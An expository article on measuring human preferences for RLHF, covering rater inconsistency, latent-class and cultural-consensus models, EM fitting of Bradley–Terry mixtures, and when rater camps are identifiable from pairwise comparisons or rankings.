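Ghafouri and colleagues question whether many ratings express a preference at all. Their paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (first titled *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*), draws on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. Political scientists in the 1960s found that the same people often gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political questions months apart. Psychologists later showed that people may choose A over B but score B higher when they rate the two separately.

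Something similar may happen with AI answers. In *PRISM-X*, participants talked to four AI models, ranked them and also rated each from 0 to 100. The model they ranked first was also the one they rated highest in only 69% of trials, compared with 25% by chance, even though they did both in the same sitting. Some mismatches may come from imprecise use of the rating scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish a preference that someone constructs from a "non-attitude", an answer from someone who has no view. If a rater chooses answer A 75% of the time across varied settings, a reward model can reasonably treat this as a weak preference. But if the choice depends on wording or on which answer came first, the model will learn to reward the wrong things.

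Researchers tested whether raters were consistent by comparing the scores that the same rater gave to similar items. They counted scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. By this measure, 20% of similar pairs were inconsistent in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Some of the PluriHarms pairs differed in ways that should affect the score, but even on pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of the scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

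They also classified 44 cases from PRISM in which a rater had given very different scores to an identical exchange. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, 4 to confusion about the task and 1 to a real but unsettled view. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the counts don't show how common each cause is among ratings in general. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine someone having a preference about the content, which helps explain why they classified all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes.

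Some of these raters may have been consistent. PRISM's participants scored up to four opening answers side by side, and a rater who used the scale to compare them would give the same greeting very different scores if it was the best of four on one occasion and the worst on another.

### What happens when developers remove inconsistent raters

In PluriHarms, raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, so inconsistency doesn't simply average out. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have used them to screen out the less consistent raters in advance.

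The result doesn't show that the new verdicts are better, and the researchers leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. The scale may also explain part of the link between consistency and severity. A rater who gives nearly every prompt 100 will rarely score two similar prompts very differently, so severe raters can look consistent without judging more carefully.

Filtering can also remove much of a camp by accident. In the speech example, camp 2 is closer to indifference, so its members repeat their choices less often. Suppose each rater judges 20 prompts twice, without remembering any, and the developer drops everyone who repeats fewer than 14 choices. This removes about 32% of camp 1 and 60% of camp 2. The overall share choosing the formal speech then rises from 53% to 61%, even though no rater was careless or changed their mind.

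The same problem arises when pay depends on consistency. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes giving raters some items twice and basing part of their contract on how often their answers match. This is fairer to a small camp than judging its members against the majority, because each rater is compared only with their own earlier answers. But it would still pay camp 2 less than camp 1 for equally careful work and reward people for remembering their answers. Comparisons with a clear right answer are still a better basis for excluding raters.

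### Separating errors from valid readings

Repeating a question won't show whether raters misread the instructions, and it can make a real but weak preference look like an error. Researchers who study whether one sentence follows from another have therefore asked raters to explain their answers.

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for disagreement that comes from genuine differences of opinion, subjectivity or multiple plausible views rather than from mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tries to separate this variation from error by collecting an explanation for each label and checking the explanations in a later round. For the speeches, "there will be clients at the dinner" would justify a choice under one reading of the prompt, while "this one is funnier" would expose a mistake if the rater had chosen the formal speech.

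Raters' explanations can also reveal differences that don't show up in their labels. In the LiveNLI dataset, raters explained their choices and could pick several labels if they were unsure. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that they picked just one in 83% of responses, so most of the disagreement was between people who each had a clear view. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13% of the data, raters who gave the same label had understood the text differently. Likewise, two raters may both pick the formal speech, one because they imagine a banquet and the other because they imagine a shy colleague who would hate teasing.

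Researchers can also review labels directly. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* examined 300 labels that three raters had given to 100 pairs of passages. Of these labels, 35% matched at least one other rater's. The paper attributed another 31% to real ambiguity, 15% to subtle cues or complicated sentences, 11% to error and 8% to task design. By this count, errors made up about a sixth of the labels that matched no other rater's.

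Such a review depends on how well reviewers can imagine why someone might have chosen a label. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, categories based on raters' own explanations agreed poorly with those that linguists had assigned to the same items (alpha = 0.30). Asking the raters is therefore safer, although they may invent reasons for choices they made carelessly.

The review of discourse labels also found that two raters often answered "no relation" when a pair of passages was hard to interpret. If they did so every time, they would look like a stable camp with a distinctive view in a repeat test, even though they shared only a way of handling uncertainty. An "I can't tell" option would help separate uncertainty from a judgment that the passages are unrelated, though hurried workers may overuse it.

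### When the rater's state changes

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work may change what raters reward. For example, someone who has spent the morning labelling violent material might prefer a reply that immediately comforts the user over one that begins with practical advice. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no results yet.

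In its model, the score of an answer depends on the rater's state z:

P(A preferred to B) = E_z[ σ( R(A | z) − R(B | z) ) ]

Here E_z is the average over the states raters were in when they made their choices. If states vary independently and pull choices in both directions around a stable preference, they act like ordinary noise, and more ratings will reduce their effect. If working conditions keep pushing raters in the same direction, more ratings only give a more precise estimate of the shifted preference.

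Shared conditions can also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of 100 raters have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, their average rating is only as precise as that of about 17 independent raters, since 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 17. Agreement between raters won't reveal the problem, because people under the same strain may agree more.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for signs of raters' psychological strain in the finished AI system, such as replies that offer strong emotional validation very early. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown their measures of this style to be reliable, and that many other things could produce it. Most public evidence of such strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing AI answers.

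The raters' choices would provide more direct evidence. If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preferences should drift during distressing work and return to their earlier pattern after a break, and raters on the same shift should drift together. Preference datasets usually omit time on task, breaks and earlier assignments, so outsiders can't check this. A developer could test it by randomly assigning some raters to do the distressing work first and others to do it last.

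### The missing long-term study

No published study appears to have tracked a split in preference data over weeks by having the same raters repeatedly judge the same or parallel pairs of AI answers. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* covers three days and has no shared items.

*PRISM-X* covers a much longer period. It brought back 530 of PRISM's participants in September 2025, nearly two years after they had described in writing how they wanted AI to behave. When shown their old statements, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although the share using AI language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. But agreeing with an old statement is easier than making the same choices again. The participants wrote new prompts and judged new answers, so the study can't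 show whether anyone stayed on the same side of a particular split.

The missing study could be small. Suppose 60 raters judge 20 parallel prompts like the farewell speech, and the same raters judge 20 more a month later. The researchers divide each session's prompts into two sets of ten, count each rater's formal choices in each set, and correlate the counts for each pair of sets.

| What is behind the split | Two sets from one session | Sets from different sessions |
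|---|---|---|
| Every rater chooses the formal answer 53% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Each rater settles on an assumption afresh in each session | 0.85 | 0 |
| Two lasting camps | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With 60 raters, the measured correlation would usually fall between −0.25 and 0.25 if the true correlation were 0, so the three cases would be easy to tell apart. Intermediate results would also be informative. For example, if a quarter of each camp changed sides during the month, the correlation between sessions would be about 0.43.

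## Grouping raters with latent-class models

A high correlation between sessions would show that differences between raters persist, but not how many groups of raters there are or who belongs to each. A latent-class model estimates both from the raters' choices. It assumes that each rater belongs to one of a few unseen groups, called latent classes, whose members share the same preferences. The idea grew out of older models that assume one true label per item and so can misclassify members of a small group as unreliable.

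### One right answer, better and worse raters

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) starts from the problem that several people record a patient's condition, some make mistakes, and nobody knows the true condition. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* gives the example of anaesthetists who each rate the health of the same patients.

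In the Dawid–Skene model, every item has one hidden true label z. Each rater r has a table of error rates, the confusion matrix, which gives the probability φ_r(z, y) that the rater reports y when the truth is z. Raters make their errors independently of each other. If π_z is the share of items whose true label is z, the probability of all the labels on item i is

P(labels on item i) = Σ_z π_z Π_r φ_r(z, y_ir)

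Dawid and Skene alternate between two calculations until the estimates stop changing. One uses the raters' error rates to find the most likely true label of each item, and the other uses those labels to count each rater's errors. The model has no term for the item itself, so, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out, it can't allow for some items being harder than others. It therefore attributes every disagreement to rater error.

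Anthropologists reached a similar idea by another route. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, asked how a researcher who doesn't know a culture can tell which informants know it well. Suppose informant i knows the answer to a question with probability D_i and otherwise guesses among L options. Informants i and j then give the same answer with probability

D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j) / L

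The researcher can observe how often each pair of informants gives the same answer, and three informants are enough to solve for every informant's competence, D. In a trial with 41 students and 40 true-or-false questions, competence estimated from matches alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. After giving competent students more weight, the researchers recovered the right answer to every question except one about the star of the film *Spartacus*, which most of the students got wrong.

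Both models infer competence from agreement, which is reasonable for trivia but can be badly wrong for preference data. Suppose camp 1 outnumbers camp 2 by four to one. Everyone judges ten prompts that depend on how formal the event is, and ten pairs in which one copy of a speech has the colleague's name wrong. The model will treat camp 1's favourites as the true answers to the first ten. If careful raters in both camps get the name right 95% of the time, camp 1 will seem to be right 89% of the time overall and camp 2 only 59%, which is not much better than random clicking.

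The model then weights each rater's votes by that rater's estimated accuracy. In a simple version with one accuracy a for each rater, the weight is log(a / (1 − a)), so a vote from camp 1 counts almost six times as much as a vote from camp 2. This further raises the probability the model assigns to camp 1's answers.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, reproduced the problem in simulations with 150 raters, 80% of them in a majority group, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied the share of items on which the two groups held different views, and how often raters ignored their own view and answered at random. Majority voting, the Dawid–Skene model and three of its relatives continued to recover the majority's labels, but recovered fewer of the minority's as the groups disagreed on more items. One of the relatives, MACE, estimates how often each rater answers at random, and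 its estimates had a correlation of only 0.58 with the true rates. For NUTMEG, which infers a separate label for each group, the correlation was 0.81.

Romney and colleagues, whose approach came to be known as cultural consensus theory, take negative values of D_i D_j as evidence that the informants don't share one body of knowledge. Two raters from different camps make the same choice on only 32% of prompts like the farewell speech. With L = 2, the matching formula then gives D_i D_j = −0.36, which is impossible for a product of two probabilities.

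To check whether there is a single truth, they use factor analysis, which tries to account for the matches between all pairs of people with a few underlying dimensions, or factors. If there is a single truth, one factor should dominate and everyone should score positively on it. In the student trial, the largest factor had a size of 13.95 and the next 2.71. The signs of the scores matter as well as the sizes of the factors, because a single factor can also account for two opposed camps. On prompts that all depend on formality, the camps have exactly opposite preferences, so one factor would account for both, with positive scores for camp 1 and negative scores for camp 2.

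### Letting groups have different right answers

*The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) presents a model intended to find "schools of thought" among people who label images. It describes each image by a short list of numbers x, and each rater by a list of weights w_r and a threshold τ_r. The rater answers yes with probability Φ(w_r · x − τ_r), where Φ rises from 0 to 1 much like the logistic function. The weights represent the features the rater pays attention to. The model estimates the images' numbers and the raters' weights together, from yes-or-no labels alone.

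In one of their experiments, the researchers came close to giving raters a hidden prior on purpose. Raters sorted 200 pictures of invented creatures called greebles into two types, with 20 raters for each picture. The researchers told some raters that the types differed in height and others that they differed in colour. The model placed the raters in two clusters that matched these instructions, using only their labels. A few of the colour raters had misread an ambiguous instruction and swapped the two types. The model gave them weights of the opposite sign, so it could still use their labels.

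In another experiment, 40 raters per photo judged whether 240 photos contained a duck. Their weights fell into roughly three clusters. Some raters accepted only ducks, some accepted ducks and grebes, and some accepted ducks, grebes and geese. Here the groups probably differ in knowledge rather than assumptions, since grebes are not ducks. The model recovered the correct label for 75.4% of photos, compared with 68.3% for majority voting.

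Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, group workers separately for each task, so two people can be in the same group for a task about buildings and in different groups for one about beauty. They had 402 online workers complete nine tasks, such as picking out which of 12 pictures showed sky. The more similar two workers' answers are, the higher the probability the model gives to their being in the same group, and the number of groups isn't fixed in advance. Workers disagreed even on the sky task, where a large group didn't count the view into space from the Moon as sky. When workers had to pick the most beautiful images, almost everyone gave a different answer.

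The model still gives lower reliability scores to workers who often side with a minority, because it assumes that the size of a worker's group on a task is roughly the worker's reliability multiplied by the task's clarity. In one task, workers had to count the humans in a picture containing 65 small human-shaped drawings. Most answered 65, but a small group answered 0, presumably because they thought drawings weren't humans. Both are fair readings of the question. Tian and Zhu's method always ranks the "65-voters" above the "0-voters", which they present as an advantage. This ranking is sensible if the goal is to find the expected count, but in a search for hidden priors it repeats the mistake of the single-truth models in a milder form.

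Some newer versions of cultural consensus theory avoid this mistake. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) assigns each person to one of several cultures, each with its own list of right answers. It models the correlation between two people's answers as the product of three numbers: how closely the first person follows their own culture, how closely the second follows theirs, and how similar the two cultures' answers are. Two competent people from opposed cultures will therefore disagree often, and the disagreement doesn't lower either one's estimated competence.

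### A mixture of Bradley–Terry models

For preference data, each class needs a set of scores instead of a list of right answers. Let π_k be the share of raters in class k, and let R_k be that class's score for each answer. The likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to all the observed choices, is

L = Π_r Σ_k π_k Π_t σ( R_k(chosen_t) − R_k(rejected_t) )

The innermost term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability of one choice t. Multiplying over t gives the probability of all of rater r's choices if r belongs to class k. The sum averages this over the classes, because r's class is unknown, and the outer product runs over all raters. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) uses a likelihood of the same form for questionnaires, where each respondent belongs to one class.

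The sum over classes should be taken once per rater, across all of that rater's comparisons. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a mixture formula for a single comparison, which averages the classes' probabilities of choosing A over B. Applying this formula to every comparison separately would treat each rater as joining a new class each time, and would lose the pattern across a rater's choices that reveals the camps. In the speech example, the probability that a rater picks the formal answer twice running would then be 28%, the same as if there were no camps, whereas with one class per rater it is 37%.

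### Expectation–maximization, step by step

If the analyst knew each rater's class, they could train a separate Bradley–Terry model on each class's choices. If they knew the scores, they could work out each rater's class. Expectation–maximization (EM) solves the two problems in turn:

1. Choose starting values for the shares π_k and the scores R_k.
2. In the expectation step, calculate the probability γ_rk that rater r belongs to class k. This is π_k Π_t σ( R_k(chosen_t) − R_k(rejected_t) ), divided by the total of the same quantity over all classes.
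3. In the maximization step, set each share π_k to the average of γ_rk over all raters. Then refit each class's scores in the usual way, but count every choice by rater r with weight γ_rk.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

Dempster, Laird and Rubin showed in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (1977) that a round of EM never lowers the likelihood, and they gave mixture models as one of its many uses.

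In the speech example, half the raters start in each camp, and raters choose the formal answer 83% of the time in camp 1 and 23% of the time in camp 2. A rater who makes one formal choice belongs to camp 1 with probability 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.23) = 78%. Longer records are easier to handle with odds, because each formal choice multiplies the odds of camp 1 by about 3.6 (83/23) and each teasing choice divides them by about 4.5 (77/17). Four formal choices and one teasing choice give odds of 3.6⁴ / 4.5, or about 37 to 1, which is a probability of 97%.

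Now suppose six raters have each judged five prompts of this kind, with these results:

| Formal choices out of five | Probability of belonging to camp 1 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 97.4% |
| 3 | 69.6% |
| 2 | 12.3% |
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 0.05% |

The probabilities add up to 2.80 raters out of six, so the maximization step lowers camp 1's share from 50% to 47%. For camp 1's new rate, each rater's formal choices count in proportion to that rater's probability:

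(5 × 0.998 + 4 × 0.974 + 3 × 0.696 + 2 × 0.123 + 1 × 0.009) / (5 × 2.80) ≈ 80%

The same sum with the remaining weights gives 24% for camp 2. In Bradley–Terry terms, the formal speech's advantage falls from 1.6 to 1.4 in camp 1 and stays close to −1.2 in camp 2. The next expectation step uses these values. After more rounds, the estimates settle at half the raters in each class, with rates of 78% and 22%.

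The rater with three formal choices counts as about 0.7 of a person in camp 1 and 0.3 in camp 2. Splitting raters this way is better than assigning each one to a single camp at every step, because it gives uncertain raters less influence on what each camp seems to prefer.

EM treats each choice as new evidence, so it is safer to leave out exact repeats. If a rater chooses the formal response twice, the probability of camp 1 rises to 93%, but it should stay at 78% if the rater copied the second choice from memory.

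### How many classes?

Adding a class never lowers the best likelihood the model can reach, so choosing by fit alone would always favour more classes. The most direct remedy is to hide some choices, fit the model to the rest and check how much probability it assigns to the hidden ones. In the speech example, a two-class model given five of a rater's choices predicts the sixth correctly 77% of the time, compared with 53% for a one-class model. Knowing every rater's camp for certain would give 80%.

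The choices to hide depend on what the classes are for. Hiding a few choices by each rater shows how well the classes predict the choices of people already in the data. To find out whether classes learned from speeches carry over to invitations, the analyst has to hide all the invitations.

Information criteria penalize each extra parameter instead of using held-out data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is −2 log L + p log n, where p is the number of parameters and n is the sample size, and lower values are better. For prompts like the farewell speech, a one-class model has one parameter, a rate, and a two-class model has three: two rates and the share of raters in one class. If 60 raters from the two camps judge five such prompts each, adding the second class would raise log L by about 26 on average. BIC favors two classes if the rise exceeds 4.1, or 5.7 if n counts the 300 choices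 instead of the 60 raters. BIC is hard to apply to reward models based on large language models, because they have billions of parameters and a second class might share most of them, so held-out choices are a better guide for those models.

A third method is to fit a one-class model, use it to generate several hundred artificial datasets, and fit one- and two-class models to each. If adding a second class often improves the fit to the artificial data as much as it does to the real data, there is no good evidence for a second class. A simpler statistic, such as the variance of the raters' formal counts out of five, can sometimes replace the refitting. For the 60 raters, this variance would be about 1.2, give or take 0.2, if they were all alike, and about 3.0 if there were two camps.

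Anders and colleagues apply similar reasoning to any number of classes, which they call cultures. They generate 500 datasets from the fitted model, compare the sizes of the factors with those in the real data, and accept the smallest number of cultures that reproduces the pattern. They tested this on simulated answers to 30 questions from three cultures of 20 people. Models with one or two cultures failed the check. The three-culture model passed and put all 60 people in the right culture. The four-culture model also passed, but it left the fourth culture empty.

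These simulated cultures were clearly different, but the researchers warn that counting factors can miss a culture that is much smaller than the largest one or gives very similar answers. In other simulations, the model could recover cultures with as few as six members if they answered 30 questions, or 25 members if they answered nine. Anders, Alario and Batchelder describe CCTpack in *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups*. This software package fits such models to true-or-false, ordered and continuous answers.

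### Classes that aren't camps

The six raters in the table made 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 formal choices. This is the average result if raters are spread evenly from "never formal" to "always formal", with no groups, yet EM still divided them into two classes. With 60 such raters, a second class would raise log L by about 21, far more than the BIC penalty, and a test against data simulated from one class would also favour it. Both tests show only that the raters aren't all alike.

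An even spread of preferences is easier to distinguish from two camps when each rater judges more prompts. With 20 prompts per rater, about 24% of raters would make 8 to 12 formal choices if preferences were evenly spread, compared with only about 4% if raters fell into two camps. The analyst should therefore plot each rater's count of formal choices before trusting the number of classes.

Some classes reflect how careful raters are. Raters who click at random may form a class whose scores are all nearly equal, and comparisons with a clear right answer will reveal them. It is harder to notice when the model splits raters who share a preference into a consistent class and an inconsistent one. Both might prefer the formal speech, for example, but choose it 90% and 65% of the time. It therefore helps to check whether two classes prefer different answers or only choose the same answer at different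 rates.

The analyst can also add a separate term for how careful each rater is, as NUTMEG does by estimating how often each rater answers at random, whatever their group. But in simulations by Ivey and colleagues, the model still overestimated how often the groups disagreed when they rarely did, and underestimated it when they nearly always did. A small difference between classes may therefore be an artefact even when the model allows for carelessness.

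Some raters keep to the middle of a scale and others prefer the ends. On a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", these habits can make raters look like moderate and passionate camps. Anders and colleagues handle this by assuming that a person's rating is a × (their impression of the right answer) + b, where a stretches or squeezes that person's use of the scale and b shifts it to one side. Wallin and Huang include response styles and language among the things that can produce classes in a questionnaire, and say that the meaning of a class needs to be checked against outside evidence.

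The fitting can also fail. EM never lowers the likelihood from one step to the next, so it can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best. If both classes start with identical scores, every rater gets a probability of 50% and the classes never separate. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) similarly notes that the quality of EM's solution is hard to guarantee for the Dawid–Skene model.

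Welinder and colleagues' model uses a different fitting method but is also sensitive to its starting point. When Tian and Zhu ran it from random starting values, most runs led to an estimate of 65 humans in the picture of drawings, but some treated the people who answered 0 as reliable and led to an estimate of 0. In those runs, the estimate for a picture of apples was 24 instead of 26, because the model relied on different people's answers. The usual precaution is to fit the model from many starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. If several very different solutions have nearly the same likelihood, the data don't determine which raters belong in the same group.

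Class numbers are also arbitrary. The formal camp may be class 1 in one run and class 2 in another, with exactly the same likelihood, which is known as label switching. An analyst who averages the two runs without noticing will get a formal rate of 53% for both classes and conclude that there are no camps. The analyst can avoid this by matching classes across runs by their preferences, for example by always making the class with the higher formal rate class 1.

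### Continuous factors instead of classes

Welinder and colleagues' model gives each rater their own weights instead of assigning raters to classes. The researchers noticed the clusters when they plotted the results. Models of this kind, often called factor models, place raters along continuous dimensions. A latent-class model is the special case in which raters can occupy only a few positions.

Factor models work better than latent-class models when raters differ in several independent ways. If raters also differ in whether they assume the audience is in a hurry, a latent-class model needs four classes to cover both assumptions. A third assumption with two versions raises that to eight, and each class has fewer raters. A factor model needs only one more dimension for each assumption. It can also represent a rater who leans slightly towards assuming a formal event. A latent-class model would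 describe that rater as an uncertain member of one class or the other.

Extra dimensions make a model more flexible, but Welinder and colleagues found in simulations that two dimensions take more data to estimate than one. The dimensions can also be hard to interpret. If an analyst rotates the raters' weights and the items' positions together, the predictions don't change, so an axis needn't correspond to any one assumption. Classes are easier to examine, because the analyst can interview typical members or read their choices.

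When each rater has judged only a few prompts, there is often too little data to tell whether a latent-class model or a continuous one is right. For 60 evenly spread raters who judge five prompts each, the best two-class model has a log-likelihood only about 0.9 below that of the true continuous distribution. It then makes sense to treat the classes as a convenient summary and avoid claims about how many kinds of rater there are.

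### What the models have found in real ratings

| Study | Ratings | Groups found | Evidence about the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney and colleagues | 41 students, 40 general-knowledge questions | 1 | Estimated competence had a correlation of 0.93 with real scores |
| Anders and colleagues | 18 students, probabilities of 30 future events | 1 | One factor dominated the correlations between students |
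| Welinder and colleagues, greebles | 200 pictures, 20 raters each | 2 | Groups matched the instructions raters received |
| Welinder and colleagues, waterbirds | 240 photos, 40 raters each | About 3 | The model recovered 75.4% of correct labels |
| Tian and Zhu | 402 workers, nine tasks | Different for each task | Reliability on five tasks usually carried over to the other four |

The greeble study provides the strongest evidence because the researchers knew which rule each rater had been told to use. It was also an easy case, since those instructions were much clearer than a hidden prior would be. The results with only one group of raters are also useful because they show that these methods don't always find divisions.

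The table offers little evidence about new items. The 75.4% for waterbirds refers to photos the raters had already labelled. Tian and Zhu did test their results on another task. They estimated workers' reliability from the sky, building, computer and beauty tasks, then checked how the same workers counted objects. The most reliable workers usually gave more consistent counts than the least reliable. This shows that workers who are careful on one task tend to be careful on another, but it doesn't show that they stay in the same group. All five rows also concern labels or estimates, whereas a choice between two long AI answers can depend on many more features.

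### Do classes match demographic groups?

The greeble groups came from what raters had been told to look for, not from their background. Wallin and Huang argue more generally that the relevant groups may reflect combinations of characteristics or unrecorded circumstances, so they may not match any single demographic variable. Xu and Jurgens describe evidence that moral values affect judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does.

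Social groups sometimes do matter, particularly when their members learn from each other. Romney and colleagues describe a study by the anthropologist Boster, who led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name the varieties of manioc. Women knew more of the names than men, and women from the same family and residential groups gave more similar answers than unrelated women did.

NUTMEG takes its groups from information about raters instead of inferring them. On real data with demographic details, Ivey and colleagues found that training on NUTMEG's labels for each group gave more accurate predictions than training on labels merged by older methods. Demographics can therefore be useful when nothing better is available. In the earlier example, however, 60% of older raters and 40% of younger ones belong to camp 1. If raters were grouped by age, the model would tend to infer "formal"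 as the older group's true answer and "teasing" as the younger group's. It would then rate the other 40% of each group as careless, the same mistake the Dawid–Skene model makes with a whole population. Ivey and colleagues note that groups inferred from raters' behaviour could replace the demographic ones, so an analyst could find the classes first and then use NUTMEG to distinguish carelessness from differences of opinion within them.

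## When choices alone cannot reveal the camps

Latent-class models find camps from several choices by the same rater. Without rater IDs, an analyst may know only what share of raters preferred each answer. A model is identifiable if enough data would narrow its parameters to a single set of values. If it isn't, collecting more ratings makes the estimate of each share more precise, but very different accounts of the raters still fit equally well.

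The farewell speeches are the simplest case. Raters choose the formal speech 53% of the time. If a share w of them choose it at rate p₁ and the rest at rate p₂, then

w p₁ + (1 − w) p₂ = 0.53

This is one equation with three unknowns, so it has many solutions besides the equal camps at 83% and 23% and the nearly indifferent population at 53%. For example, three-quarters of raters could be at 60% and one-quarter at 32%.

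Identifiability here means being able to recover each group's size and scores. Even if we knew the groups exactly, we would still have to work out whether their scores come from their assumptions or their values.

### Longer rankings

Comparing more answers at once doesn't always help reveal the camps. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers. Suppose half the raters rank them A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In pairwise comparisons, A beats B half the time, C beats D half the time, and A and B always beat C and D. If half the raters instead rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D, every pairwise result is still the same. Rankings of three answers are the same too, because no set of three answers includes both the pair A and B and the pair C and D.

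The two populations differ in whether the raters who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. A ranking of all four answers would reveal this, as would two separate comparisons linked by a rater ID.

The usual model for rankings is Plackett–Luce, in which a rater picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking an answer is proportional to e^R, where R is that answer's score. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

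Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that if each anonymous rater ranks the same m answers once, k groups are not identifiable when m ≤ 2k − 1. Two groups therefore need rankings of at least four answers, three groups need at least six, and twelve need at least 24. The proof constructs two different populations that produce the same rankings:

1. Imagine groups that differ only in how much they like one answer and consider all the others equally good. The probability of a ranking then depends only on where that one answer comes, so m numbers describe each group.
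2. Take 2k such groups. Because 2k is larger than m, some weighted sum of their lists of numbers equals zero.
3. Zhao and colleagues show how to make half the weights positive and half negative. Moving the negative half to the other side of the equation, and rescaling, gives two populations of k groups each that produce every ranking equally often.

Suppose raters rank a funny poem and two equally good speeches. In one population, 70% of raters put the poem first 40% of the time, and the other 30% put it first 80% of the time. In another, 20% of raters put it first 20% of the time, and the other 80% put it first 60% of the time. Both populations put the poem first in 52% of rankings, second in 29% and last in 19%. Even unlimited rankings from anonymous raters could not show which population produced them.

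Researchers have interpreted groups from models that fail this condition. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Gormley and Murphy that found four voting blocs in an Irish election dataset with five alternatives. Identifying four groups would require at least eight alternatives, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes just as well.

### Why the results on pairwise comparisons seem to conflict

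When m ≤ 2k − 1, some populations are impossible to tell apart, but they may be rare. Fang and colleagues distinguish strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions, from generic identifiability, which allows exceptions that randomly drawn parameters have zero probability of matching. Zhao and colleagues proved that many more groups are generically identifiable once rankings contain six or more answers. Rankings of eight answers are enough for six groups, and rankings of ten are enough for 24.

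The same distinction reconciles two seemingly contradictory results about pairs. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that pairwise comparisons never strictly identify two groups, however many answers there are. But *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that two Bradley–Terry groups are generically identifiable from pairs alone if there are at least five answers and the data cover every pair. This result doesn't require any two choices to come from the same rater.

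Counting equations suggests why the threshold is five answers. With n answers, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each gives one observed share. There are 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 independent score gaps for each of the two groups, plus the groups' relative size. Four answers give six shares for seven unknowns, while five give ten shares for nine. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry to show that if one suitable example has a unique solution, almost all cases do, and then checked an example by computer.

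Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about pairs. In their model, each answer has known features, such as relevance and style, and each rater has a weight for every feature. Suppose half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite. Whenever one group chooses an answer with probability q, the other chooses it with probability 1 − q, so every pooled comparison comes out at 50%. Raters with no preferences would produce the same result, and adding more answers does not change it. Generic identifiability allows such exceptions, so the proof is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result.

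Hidden priors can easily produce this exception. If camp 2 put the probability of a formal event at 0.1 instead of 0.2, the formal speech's advantage would be 1.6 in camp 1 and −1.6 in camp 2.

Camps that are almost opposite are identifiable in principle but very hard to detect without rater IDs. Suppose the original two camps compare five speeches spaced evenly from the formal one to the teasing one. A single like-minded population could match all ten pooled shares to within about 0.6 percentage points. An 80% chance of showing that the raters weren't all alike would require about 370,000 anonymous votes. With rater IDs, 60 people judging five prompts each would be enough.

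The evidence from anonymous pairs also depends on the exact shape of the logistic function. The data never include two choices known to come from the same person, so camps show up only as small departures from what a single Bradley–Terry model predicts. If raters' errors don't follow the logistic function, the analyst could mistake the mismatch for a second camp.

### Choosing from three answers

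Chidambaram and colleagues argue that one choice per rater is enough if the rater picks a favourite from three answers instead of two. If the exactly opposite camps could also choose a polite speech halfway between the formal and teasing ones, each camp would pick it 27% of the time, and the other two speeches would get 36% each overall. Raters with no preference would pick each speech a third of the time. If a speech's score rises or falls steadily with its formality, a single like-minded population would never pick the middle one least often, so the three-way choices reveal a division that pairwise comparisons do not.

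The general theorem, which comes from a 2012 economics paper by Fox and colleagues, recovers the whole distribution of raters' weights, whatever the number of groups. It makes four main assumptions:

- Scores are a weighted sum of known features, which are the same for all raters.
- The features vary freely in every direction, including by small amounts.
- The prompts and answers a rater sees don't depend on the rater's preferences.
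- Very extreme weights are rare.

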